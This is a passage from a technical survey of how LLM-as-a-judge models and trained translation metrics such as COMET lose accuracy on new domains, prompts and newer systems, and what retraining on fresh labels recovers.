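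For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained a judge from DeBERTa, a small language model built to classify text rather than write it. It beat all four released judges on every adversarial set, though only narrowly on Neighbor and Manual. The researchers suggest that models trained to write fluent, wordy text also learn to score such text higher when they judge. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also writes text and did best on all five sets.

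In another test, Huang and colleagues asked the judges to assess a single aspect, either factual accuracy, toxicity or safety. For Auto-J and Prometheus, they compared a prompt naming the aspect with the judge's original, general prompt. On factual accuracy in question answering, Auto-J scored 58.3 per cent with the specific prompt and 59.6 with the general one, while GPT-4 scored 72.5. Prometheus did slightly worse with the specific prompt on all three factuality sets and on toxicity. Huang and colleagues infer that both judges had lost the general ability to follow instructions. Their results include one large exception, on the safety test SALAD-Bench, where the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.77 to 86.88. Auto-J evidently could use an instruction about safety, at least in that test's pairwise format.

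They also tried two standard ways of improving a prompt. When asked to reason before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept to their old output format and did not reason first, which is direct evidence of lost flexibility. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.17 to 41.14. This is weaker evidence, because the same technique lowered GPT-4's accuracy on that test by 11 points.

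### Do fine-tuned judges become classifiers?

Huang and colleagues argue that these failures occur because fine-tuning on one task with one fixed prompt turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. Such a model maps inputs like those in its training data to the labels it was trained on, and no longer uses its wider abilities.

To test the idea, they trained three new judges on each team's data: Vicuna writing its verdict in words as usual, Vicuna with its text-writing layer replaced by one that outputs only a label or score, and the DeBERTa classifier, which is about 20 times smaller. If judging drew on the large model's ability to write and reason, the first version should have scored highest. On JudgeLM's test the three scored 82.44, 82.16 and 81.30 per cent. On Prometheus's test their correlations with the labels were 0.826, 0.846 and 0.835. DeBERTa fell well behind only on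 Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the texts were too long for it.

The three judges also gave similar verdicts. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated with one another at 0.954 to 0.977, but with GPT-4's scores at only about 0.63. The judges agreed with one another much more closely than with the correct labels, which means that they shared many mistakes as well as correct answers. They had learned the same habits from the same data, despite their different architectures.

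This is good evidence about familiar inputs, but the three versions could differ on new ones, and the large models might do better there. On LLMBar's GPTInst set, DeBERTa scored 16 points higher than JudgeLM. A classifier of answer pairs can also be useful well beyond its own training set, as Auto-J's result on PandaLM's test shows.

Huang and colleagues kept the classifier claim when their study appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) cites the claim as a reason to train a dedicated judge for whole software projects, since such classifiers do very well on the task they were trained for. This reading and the more cautious one both fit the data, because a narrow judge is acceptable for a developer with one stable task but not for one who expects the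 task to change.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

Huang and colleagues propose to keep the cheap fine-tuned judge for cases it handles well and send the rest to GPT-4. They call the method CascadedEval. It needs a measure of the judge's confidence, which they take from the probabilities the judge assigns to possible next words as it writes its verdict. For a verdict of T words (strictly, word pieces), the measure is the average entropy

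H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v),

where pₜ(v) is the probability of word v at position t. If the judge gives one word a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy at that position is about 0.06. If it is split evenly between two words, the entropy is 0.69. Low entropy therefore means high confidence. They then subtract the entropy that the base model, before its training as a judge, assigns to the same verdict. The aim is to isolate the confidence that came from that training.

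Sending the half of the cases on which JudgeLM was least confident to GPT-4 raised accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.17 to 75.08 per cent, compared with 75.78 for GPT-4 alone, with half as many GPT-4 calls. JudgeLM scored 79.76 on the half it was confident about, which implies that it scored about 57 on the other half, where GPT-4 must have scored about 70. Across four tests, JudgeLM averaged 69.68 alone and 77.51 when GPT-4 took the low-confidence cases, compared with 78.92 for GPT-4 alone.

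Subtracting the base model's entropy made little difference, since plain entropy identified the reliable cases about equally well. A more serious limitation is that the method catches only errors the judge is unsure about. A judge that has learned to prefer fluent answers may be confident when a fluent answer is wrong. LLMBar would have been a natural test of this, but Huang and colleagues report no hand-over results for it. Later methods choose the confidence threshold so that the hand-over comes with a statistical guarantee.

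### JudgeLM's own tests on new material

Zhu and colleagues had already tested JudgeLM outside its training data, and their results look better. On PandaLM's test, the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM agreed with people 65.07 per cent of the time and the 33-billion-parameter version 75.18 per cent. PandaLM scored 59.26 per cent and GPT-4 66.47. Zhu and colleagues calculate that 49 per cent of the test's questions belong to categories missing from JudgeLM's own benchmark, such as business or summarising. The figures for PandaLM and GPT-4 come from PandaLM's developers and are 9 to 10 points lower than those Huang and colleagues measured, so it is uncertain whether the larger JudgeLM outperforms GPT-4. But JudgeLM improves substantially with size, and Huang and colleagues tested only the smallest version.

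This is again transfer from one pairwise comparison task to another. ToxicChat instead asks for a verdict on a single text. Zhu and colleagues measured 89.66 per cent accuracy on it for JudgeLM-33B and 88.08 per cent for GPT-4, but Huang and colleagues, using their own prompts, got 94.5 per cent from GPT-4. A fine-tuned judge's standing against GPT-4 therefore depends partly on how well the tester prompts GPT-4.

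Zhu and colleagues also adapted JudgeLM, which scores answers in pairs, to mark single answers. They put a reference answer in the first position, stated in the prompt that this answer had scored 10, and had JudgeLM score the second. With this kind of set-up, JudgeLM-33B agreed with people on 91.74 per cent of short answers to questions about images, although it was given only text. GPT-4's agreement was 86.70 per cent without examples and 95.58 per cent with seven. As with Prometheus, the judge could be used on a new format once the tester had converted it to the old one.

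They had also noticed a milder format problem in their own training experiments. A judge trained without reference answers agreed with GPT-4 on 75.87 per cent of pairs when the prompt had no references, but on only 73.09 per cent when it included them, although references should help. With references, the judge also favoured the first answer much more strongly. Training on both kinds of prompt removed the problem and raised agreement with references to 80.35 per cent.

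### Whether newer judges have the same weakness

*JudgeBench* (2024) retested the older judges on 350 pairs of answers to hard questions. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong, so differences in style gave little help. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the right answer in both orders. PandaLM scored 13.14 per cent, the JudgeLM models 25 to 36, Auto-J 36.57 and the Prometheus 2 models 35 to 40. Random guessing would score 25 per cent under this rule, so JudgeLM-7B scored about what random guessing would, and most of the others did better. *JudgeBench* describes the scores as well below a random baseline of 50 per cent, but that baseline would apply only if each pair were judged in a single order.

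The low scores also do not show that fine-tuning was to blame. GPT-4o, which was not trained as a judge, scored only 50.86 with a simple prompt and 56.57 with a better one. For the four models compared, accuracy as a judge was close to accuracy at answering the questions directly. The older judges were built on small models from 2023 and may have been unable to do the mathematics. Judges that the company Skywork fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, a newer open model, scored 53.43 and 57.43, both higher than their base models' scores.

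Later judges have also had problems with format. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, asked for yes-or-no verdicts on eight custom criteria, such as harm to a brand's reputation. Prometheus 2, which was designed for custom criteria, did worse than an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size on seven of the eight. Biskupski and Kleber suspect that the yes-or-no format was new to it, or that it did worse without the reference answers it relies on. They tested only 534 items, all labelled by one person, but the result fits the earlier pattern.

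Developers have begun to train judges to avoid this problem. *FairJudge* (2026) starts from evidence that a judge's scores for two answers can contradict its choice between them, and rewards the judge when its scores and choice agree. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) turns single-answer training items into pairs to make it clearer which difference determines the label.

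*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) mixes one part general training data with four parts judging data so that the model keeps its other abilities. Its 32-billion-parameter judge, RISE-32B, scored 92.7 on RewardBench, but Zhang and colleagues later found it sensitive to an added instruction.

Reinforcement learning has helped too. In *JudgeLRM* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way beat both JudgeLM and a supervised judge built on the same base model, and a 3-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4 on PandaLM's test. *JudgeLRM* attributes the gains to better reasoning, but reports a correlation of only 0.20 between a category's need for reasoning and the improvement.

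### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Prompted judges avoid over-specialised training, but a good result on one benchmark is still a poor guide to the next. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 prompted judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

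κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. According to the paper's abstract, judges moved by up to 14 places between benchmarks, but the largest move in its full results is 15 places. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, with a kappa of 0.465, and 20th on JudgeBench, with 0.283. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to fifth on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most stable rank, placing first, second and first on the three benchmarks.

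Some of these changes in rank mean little. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges had a kappa between 0.376 and 0.511, and the judges in fifth to twelfth place were only 0.024 apart, so a tiny change could move a judge several places. JudgeBench scores ranged more widely, from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama's low rank there reflects a real gap, since Kimi K2.5, just behind it on MT-Bench, scored 0.720. The benchmarks also measure different things, since MT-Bench records which answer people preferred and JudgeBench records which answer is correct. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were almost level on MT-Bench but scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so these figures may understate what the newest judges can do.

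Newer models continue the pattern. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Kimi K3 beats Gemma 4 31B on JudgeBench but loses to it on Arena-Expert in both configurations compared. Rankings also change with the wording of the prompt. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares judges under three prompts for each of 35 combinations of language and criterion. The same judge came first under all three prompts in only four combinations.

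### Replacing one judge with another

Unstable rankings cause problems in practice when a developer replaces a judge with a newer one and compares the new scores with the old. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) studied such replacements in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using four benchmarks, including LLMBar and PandaLM's test set. The judges were four sizes of the open model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

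Increasing Qwen3's size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised its accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3 to 67.8 per cent, but its accuracy on PandaLM's test went from 77.9 to 76.9 per cent. A developer who had checked only PandaLM's test would have seen no benefit from the larger judge. No MiniMax release reliably improved on the previous one on any of the pairwise collections. A different model led each collection: GLM-5.1 on LLMBar with 90.0 per cent, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM's test, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of human preferences from Chatbot Arena.

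In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals, and fixed their predictions and analysis in advance. They describe three kinds of change in the scores. All scores may move up or down together, which a developer can correct by recalibrating. The order of the proposals may change, so that the developer has to score everything again. Or the new judge may stop distinguishing between proposals, which no correction of its scores can fix.

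The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by a third of a standard deviation. Zhang and Yang class this mainly as a shift of the whole scale, but 37 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent were also different, which a uniform shift would not cause. Randomness in the judges' answers may account for part of this change.

The newer version of Mistral Small gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, and 59 per cent of the top selection changed. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. The model failed at turning its assessment into a score, and rewording the prompt partly fixed this.

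Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 calls before any switch, using a fixed set of texts, including some known to be good and some known to be flawed. These texts have to come from the judge's intended task. On 48 code reviews, the same Mistral version still distinguished good work from bad.

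## Controlled training experiments: new domains, newer systems and new questions

Released judges differ in so many ways that a cross-test rarely shows why one of them does badly. In a controlled training experiment, researchers train the same base model twice, changing only the training data, and test both versions on the same texts. Any difference in performance then comes from the data.

The most informative design is to train one evaluator on old material and another on new material, then test each on both. If the first evaluator does worse on the new material, comparing it with the second on the same texts helps show whether it lacked the right training or the new material is harder to judge.

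### How COMET learns to score a translation

Zouhar and colleagues used retraining, mainly of COMET, to find out why translation metrics do worse on biomedical text. COMET starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on text in many languages. This model turns the source text, the translation and the human reference each into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A small network then computes a score from the vectors and combinations of them. COMET-QE, the version for translations without a reference, uses only the source and the translation.

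Training adjusts the model to minimise the mean squared error,

L = (1/n) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is the human score for translation i and ŷᵢ is COMET's prediction. It has two stages, first on WMT's marks from 0 to 100 (called direct assessments, or DA) and then on error counts by professionals (called MQM). Some annotators are stricter than others, so Zouhar and colleagues put each annotator's scores on a common scale before the second stage. Training on the raw scores was very unstable.

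The small network starts with random parameters, so it learns to turn vectors into scores entirely from WMT's ratings. WMT often keeps the same domains, such as news, from one year to the next, so a metric trained on past WMT ratings and tested on the latest ones is often tested on domains it has already seen. The organisers of WMT's 2022 metrics competition had called fine-tuned metrics robust to different domains, but Zouhar and colleagues suspected that this overlap explained part of the metrics' good results.

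BERTScore is a useful comparison for COMET because it can use the same XLM-RoBERTa model without any human ratings. It uses the model's vectors to match each word of the translation to the most similar word in the reference, then combines the similarities by a fixed formula. If COMET does worse in a new domain and BERTScore doesn't, the cause is probably COMET's extra training.

### A biomedical test set

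Zouhar and colleagues took translations of scientific abstracts from 21 entries in WMT's 2021 biomedical competition, covering 11 language pairs. The existing references came from published abstracts, which non-native speakers or even translation software may have written, so the team commissioned new ones from professionals. Other annotators checked the new references for errors, and a further group of translators corrected the errors they found. Then 46 linguists with biomedical experience marked the errors in the systems' translations, with one person rating every version of a given document. This produced about 25,000 judgements. The team kept a quarter for training and development and the rest for testing.

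Annotators found no errors in 72 per cent of the biomedical segments, compared with 45 per cent in WMT's usual data, but the faulty biomedical segments were worse, with an average score of −7.6 instead of −4.1. Fluency problems made up 66 per cent of the biomedical errors and 47 per cent of WMT's.

These differences make raw correlations hard to compare. Two biomedical segments picked at random would both be free of errors about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent at WMT, and ties of this kind affect Kendall's tau whatever the quality of the metric. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's gain over three surface metrics, which compare a translation with the reference as strings of characters or words:

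gain = τ(metric) − average τ(BLEU, chrF, TER).

chrF counts shared sequences of characters, and TER counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference. Besides the assumption that surface metrics work equally well in every domain, the comparison needs a second one, that equal differences in tau mean equal differences in quality.

The table gives the correlations with human judgements on single segments and the gains calculated from them.

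| Metric | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical | Gain, WMT | Gain, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface metrics, average | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Prism, with reference | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| COMET-MQM, 2021 | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| COMET-DA, 2021 | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET-QE, 2021 | 0.294 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.037 |
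| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
| GEMBA, prompted | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |

COMET-MQM and BLEURT are both trained on human ratings. In the new domain, COMET-MQM lost more than half of its gain, and BLEURT fell below the surface metrics. BERTScore and Prism, which scores a translation by the probability that a paraphrasing model assigns to it, kept most or all of their gains. GEMBA lost all of its gain, but it prompts a closed model whose training data are unknown.

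The assumption about surface metrics is doubtful, because BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 on WMT to 0.213 on the biomedical texts, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. At least one of them therefore depends on the domain. COMET-MQM's gain over the baseline would have shrunk by 0.039 if TER were the only baseline, and by 0.158 if BLEU were. The size of the domain effect is therefore quite uncertain. Its direction is better supported, since the raw correlation fell for all seven fine-tuned metrics in the comparison and rose for BERTScore and Prism.

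COMET was nevertheless the best metric on biomedical text in absolute terms. COMET-DA reached 0.284, compared with 0.267 for a reference-free version of Prism and 0.213 for BLEU. Someone choosing among these metrics for biomedical translation should still have picked COMET, though preferably not the version that did best at WMT.

### Finding the cause by retraining

Zouhar and colleagues tested three possible explanations for COMET's poor result in biomedicine by retraining it, mainly for three language pairs. The base model might have handled medical text badly, COMET's design might have been unsuited to such text, or COMET might have learned something general early in training and then lost it.

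To look for forgetting, they varied the number of passes through each set of WMT ratings. After one pass through the 0-to-100 marks, COMET's correlation was 0.324 on WMT text and 0.282 on biomedical text. Eight further passes through the error counts changed these to 0.323 and 0.270. The biomedical figure fell slightly but never sharply, so COMET had been weaker in biomedicine from the start. The first pass had also raised the correlation by about 0.21 in both domains, so training on ratings of WMT text evidently helped COMET a good deal on medical abstracts too.

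They then improved the base model, XLM-RoBERTa, by training it further to predict hidden words in biomedical text in four languages. The model became better at predicting such text, and BERTScore improved with it, but COMET did not. Prism also improved when the team fine-tuned its translation model. A better base model thus helped the metrics that apply a fixed formula to it, while the bottleneck in COMET was its training on human ratings.

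Finally, the researchers added biomedical judgements to COMET's training. The average correlation over eight training runs was 0.287 without them, 0.313 with 1,000 and 0.328 with 6,000. The first 1,000 judgements produced almost two thirds of the improvement, although this was a small number compared with WMT's 71,000 error-count ratings for training. COMET's design could therefore handle biomedical text once its training ratings included such text.

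However, the added judgements covered translations by the same 21 systems as the test set and came from the same pool of linguists. COMET may therefore have learned those linguists' standards, or those systems' typical mistakes, as well as medical language. Ratings of other systems by other people would show how much of the improvement came from the domain itself.

*Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* (Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026) avoids part of this problem by defining a text's domain as the collection it comes from, because topic labels such as "medical" can cover anything from clinical reports to public health leaflets. The thesis argues that evaluators that work without a reference are especially vulnerable to a change of domain because they depend on scarce human ratings, and it finds that training on data from the target domain improves them.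 COMET-QE lost about three quarters of its gain over the surface metrics, which fits this argument.

### The same annotators in every domain

Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) object in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that earlier studies changed the annotators and translation systems along with the domain. They collected 18,800 human annotations of errors for three language pairs. Within each pair, the same annotators rated the same six systems on news, which the metrics' training had covered, and on two technical domains, which it hadn't.

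The metrics seemed robust on single segments, with agreement of up to 0.69, but most of this robustness disappeared when Schmidt and colleagues accounted for disagreement between the annotators. For example, a metric might agree with people at 0.60 in both news and chemistry, while two people agree with each other at 0.65 on news and 0.90 on chemistry. The metric would then do nearly as well as another person in news but fall far short in chemistry. In the actual chemistry data, the metrics reached 0.78 to 0.83 and people reached 0.96.

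Averaging several people's annotations raised agreement between annotators by up to 0.11, which shows how much noise a single annotator can add. Schmidt and colleagues recommend judging a metric in each domain by its distance from human agreement. This avoids assuming that BLEU works equally well in every domain, but it requires at least two people to rate every text.

A new kind of text can be a harder test than a new subject. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) studied subtitles containing Russian memes, translated into English under several conditions. Three neural metrics that use no reference, all among the strongest at recent WMT competitions, had near-zero or negative correlations with human scores on average. On the meme passages, they tended to rank translations made without help among the best and those made with an analysis of the meme among the worst, while the human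 judge did the opposite. The metrics gave higher scores to renderings close to the source, which work for most news sentences but not for jokes. A language model that judged the whole text did no better than the metrics. The human scores all came from one person.

### New languages at WMT

WMT's own competitions have since moved away from familiar material. The 2025 competition covered 16 language pairs, many of them new, and its organisers selected difficult source texts automatically. Segments were longer, often whole paragraphs, and some came from speech transcripts. The table gives average results from Lavie and colleagues for the 14 pairs with reference translations. The first column is pairwise accuracy on translations of the same segment, with ties counted as Deutsch and colleagues proposed. The second measures how well each evaluator reproduces the human ranking of whole systems,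 including how certain the differences between systems are.

| Evaluator | Single segments | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| COMET, 2022 | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| Trained metric given only the translation | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| COMETKiwi, 2022 | 0.484 | 0.526 |

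YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which compare word vectors and are not trained on human ratings, both beat COMET and MetricX-25. So did chrF, which only counts matching characters. COMETKiwi, which is trained on human ratings and uses the source but no reference, did worse at the segment level than a control metric that never receives the source. GPT-4.1 also did slightly worse than the control on segments, but it was the best at ranking systems.

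The order resembles Zouhar and colleagues' finding, and Lavie and colleagues write that trained evaluators underperform in unseen domains. We can't tell from the competition whether the new languages caused the reversal, because the difficulty and length of the texts also changed. The organisers call the result surprising and ask for further analysis. Their data show one other cause. Excluding the translation systems likely to have been tuned to metrics raised COMET's score for ranking from 0.709 to 0.770.

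The untrained metrics also depend heavily on good references. YiSi-1's score for ranking systems was 0.163 lower in language pairs with poor references than in those with excellent ones, whereas COMET's was only 0.043 lower. So chrF or YiSi-1 is a safer choice for a new language only if the test set has good reference translations.

In the new languages, some systems made a new kind of error, writing Serbian in Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic, or answering in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well evaluators could detect catastrophic translations, those with a human score below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which combines the share of such translations that an evaluator flags with the share of its flags that are correct. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86 per cent, Claude 4 reached 73, COMET 42 and chrF 17. These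 figures would probably be lower in ordinary use, because they use the cut-off that worked best for each evaluator on the same data.

*XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of matched quality in different languages and found that the metrics' scores still depended on the language. Averaging scores across languages can therefore rank systems differently than people do. The paper proposes rescaling the scores so that their distributions line up across languages.

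For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) emphasised judging translations in context. According to *Hy-MT3*, which used the official results for eight priority language directions, all evaluators based on large language models clearly beat chrF, the 2022 version of COMET and its successor xCOMET. The best entry scored 0.924 at ranking translation systems. By late 2026, large language models were thus well ahead of the older trained metrics, but comparing finished evaluators again does not show why.

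### Judges and newer systems

A judge can also become outdated when the systems it judges change, even if the subject stays the same. Xie and colleagues' classifier lost more accuracy when the answers came from other models than when the subject changed. Safety judges have the same problem whenever a new chatbot appears.

Singh and colleagues designed an experiment for this kind of shift. They describe the input to a pairwise judge as a draw from

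X = Q × R × R,

where Q is the distribution of questions and R is the distribution of responses. A new examination paper changes Q. A new generation of language models changes R, even if the questions remain the same. The experiment changes one and holds the other fixed.

The questions came from two collections with known answers. DeepScaleR has about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the models fell into two groups. The weak models, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen 2, were right 17 to 26 per cent of the time, and the strong ones, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, were right 42 to 50 per cent of the time. The strong models were mostly newer, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of its ability.

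Each item for the judge paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by learning that one model's style usually goes with correct answers. Singh and colleagues also kept only questions that occurred in both the weak and the strong data. They trained the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges (the final number in each name is the size in billions of parameters). They didn't train any judge on its own base model's answers, in case judges treat their own writing differently.

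GPT-4o generated example judgements with reasoning, and the researchers sorted them by whether the verdict was correct. They compared three training recipes. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to imitate the correct judgements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of correct judgements relative to incorrect ones. The third combines the two.

Let J_weak be a judge trained on weak models' answers and J_strong one trained on strong models' answers. Acc_weak and Acc_strong are accuracies on the two kinds of answer, counting a verdict only if it is right in both orders. Singh and colleagues define:

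FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

QuestionGen = Acc(unseen questions) − Acc(seen questions)

FutureProof measures how an old judge's performance changes when it evaluates new systems instead of old ones. RefreshAdvantage measures how much retraining improves performance on the new systems, and BackCompatibility measures how much the same retraining improves or worsens performance on the old ones. QuestionGen compares performance on questions seen in training with performance on unseen questions. The answers to both sets of questions are new, but they come from the same group of models as the training answers.

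The accuracies of Ministral-8B on DeepScaleR, trained with the combined recipe, make a convenient example. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Weak answers, unseen questions | Strong answers, unseen questions | Weak answers, seen questions | Strong answers, seen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.81 | 29.14 | 33.87 | 28.72 |
| Weak answers | 56.72 | 53.26 | 61.39 | 56.41 |
| Strong answers | 58.82 | 60.86 | 62.25 | 67.30 |

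On unseen questions, the old judge, trained on weak answers, scored 56.72 on the older systems and 53.26 on the newer ones, a FutureProof of −3.46. The judge retrained on strong answers scored 60.86 on the newer systems, a RefreshAdvantage of 7.60 over the old judge. It was also slightly better on the older systems, where it scored 58.82, a BackCompatibility of 2.10. Both judges scored lower on unseen questions than on seen ones. QuestionGen was −4.67 for the old judge (56.72 against 61.39) and −6.44 for the retrained one (60.86 against 67.30).

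### Are strong models' answers simply harder to judge?

FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of base model and recipe on DeepScaleR, with losses of 0.9 to 6.2 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on older answers do not generalise reliably to stronger systems. But FutureProof compares two different sets of answers, and a strong model's errors may be subtler than a weak model's and so harder for any judge to detect.

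The untrained models, which had learned from neither set of answers, also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong models' answers. They lost 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the nine judges trained on weak answers. On MMLU-Pro, the untrained models lost about 1.3 points on average and the trained judges about 0.9. Negative FutureProof values are therefore about what one would expect from difficulty alone. The comparison is rough, because the untrained models scored close to the 25 per cent that guessing would give and so had less room to fall.

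RefreshAdvantage controls for difficulty, because both judges face the same strong answers and only their training differs. It was positive in all nine cases on DeepScaleR, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points and averaging 4.1. Supervised fine-tuning gained at most 2 points, while DPO and the combined recipe gained 4 to 7.6. The gains on MMLU-Pro were smaller, from 1.3 to 4.4 points. An old judge performs worse on new systems than it could with up-to-date training, and RefreshAdvantage is much better evidence of this than FutureProof.

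On DeepScaleR, the match between training and test answers clearly mattered. If strong models' answers were simply better training data for any purpose, retraining on them should also have helped on weak answers. But BackCompatibility was negative in six of nine cases and averaged −1.1, so retraining gained about four points on new systems and lost about one on old ones. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong answers also scored higher on strong answers than on weak ones. On MMLU-Pro, four of the six retrained judges improved on weak answers too, which suggests that part of the gain there came from generally better data.

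In Singh and colleagues' full results, the 7.6-point gain is for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe, although they attribute it to Mistral-24B with DPO. With DPO, Mistral-24B gained 4.4 points and Ministral-8B gained 4.3, which does not support their inference that larger judges benefit more from new data. Mistral-24B with DPO also lost 2.3 points on old systems, contradicting the abstract's claim that DPO consistently improved performance on them.

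### Updating an old judge instead of replacing it

Training a new judge from scratch for every generation of systems is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried continual training. They started with judges trained with DPO for three passes on weak answers, then trained them for one more pass on strong answers. The table shows accuracy on DeepScaleR's unseen questions.

| Judge | Answers tested | Trained on weak | Weak, then strong | Trained on strong |
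|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | weak | 39.41 | 40.07 | 39.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | strong | 33.94 | 37.22 | 40.91 |
| Ministral-8B | weak | 56.41 | 55.28 | 57.15 |
| Ministral-8B | strong | 54.86 | 54.84 | 59.15 |
| Mistral-24B | weak | 68.56 | 66.83 | 66.30 |
| Mistral-24B | strong | 65.36 | 66.08 | 69.73 |

Continual training improved FutureProof for all three judges, and Singh and colleagues describe it as a more balanced way to adapt. Accuracy on strong answers rose by 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, but did not improve for Ministral. FutureProof is the difference between accuracy on strong and weak answers, so it also improves when accuracy on weak answers falls. That fall explains all of Ministral's improvement and most of Mistral-24B's. All three judges remained about four points behind those trained on strong answers from the start.

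On questions seen in training, continual training helped the three judges more evenly, adding 2.5 to 3.3 points for each on strong models' answers. The additional pass was shorter than full training, and its effect depended on a setting that controls how far DPO may move the judge from its starting point. With a looser setting, Llama gained 4.5 points on strong models' answers to unseen questions, but the other two judges lost accuracy. Singh and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of mixing old and new answers in a single training run.

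### New questions

The judges' accuracy fell more on unseen questions than on unseen systems. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the drop reached 10.2 points for Mistral-24B trained on strong answers with the combined recipe. Supervised fine-tuning produced the smallest drops in most cases, but judges trained this way were less accurate overall.

The trained judges had an advantage on seen questions because they had been trained on them, even though the answers they judged were new. A difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain this advantage, since the untrained models scored almost the same on seen and unseen questions, with differences between −1.7 and +0.4 points.

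The judges may have memorised solutions to the training problems. Each training item showed a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, and many items could share a problem. A judge that had learned a problem's answer, say 42, could recognise a correct new response without checking its reasoning. Larger models usually memorise more, which would fit the large losses of Mistral-24B. Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could have changed the numbers in the seen problems and checked whether the advantage disappeared.

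Most of what the judges learned still carried over to unseen questions. Training raised Mistral-24B's accuracy in judging strong models' answers from 37.7 to 81.3 per cent on seen questions and from 38.0 to 71.1 per cent on unseen ones, so the gain on unseen questions was about three quarters as large. The unseen questions came from the same collection as the seen ones, and the gain could well be smaller on new kinds of problem.

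A test set is therefore not independent of the judge's training data if the two share questions, even when the answers are new. A judge that looks accurate on a familiar benchmark could lose several points of accuracy on the next year's questions, even if the same systems answer them.

### What fresh labels can repair

In both studies, training on labels from the new distribution recovered much of the lost performance. COMET's score rose from 0.287 to 0.328 with 6,000 biomedical judgements, and judges retrained on newer answers gained about four points on average on DeepScaleR. The base models stayed the same, so the gains came from relevant training data rather than a larger or newer model.

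The cost of those labels varies greatly. Biomedical ratings require paid specialists, although the first 1,000 ratings produced most of the improvement. In mathematics, a program can compare each answer with the stored solution, so Singh and colleagues could build 70,000 training pairs for each group of systems without human grading. A program cannot check qualities such as style or helpfulness in this way, so people would have to judge each new generation of answers.

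Zouhar and colleagues added new ratings to old ones, whereas judges improved most when new answers replaced the old ones. Adding new answers in a short later round of training helped judges much less. Neither study tested its updated evaluators on a third domain or a third generation of systems, so it is unclear whether updating makes an evaluator more general or only makes it work well on a second domain or generation.

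## Perturbation tests: does the score move when it should, and only then

The experiments above compare evaluators with different training. A perturbation test compares one evaluator's scores for a text before and after a known alteration. If the alteration damaged the text, the score should fall. If it changed something irrelevant, such as the order of two answers being compared, the verdict should stay the same. The tester doesn't need a human score for each text, because the alteration determines what should happen. An evaluator has to pass both halves of the test, since it could ignore every irrelevant change by giving all texts a 3, or catch all damage by giving every altered text a 1.

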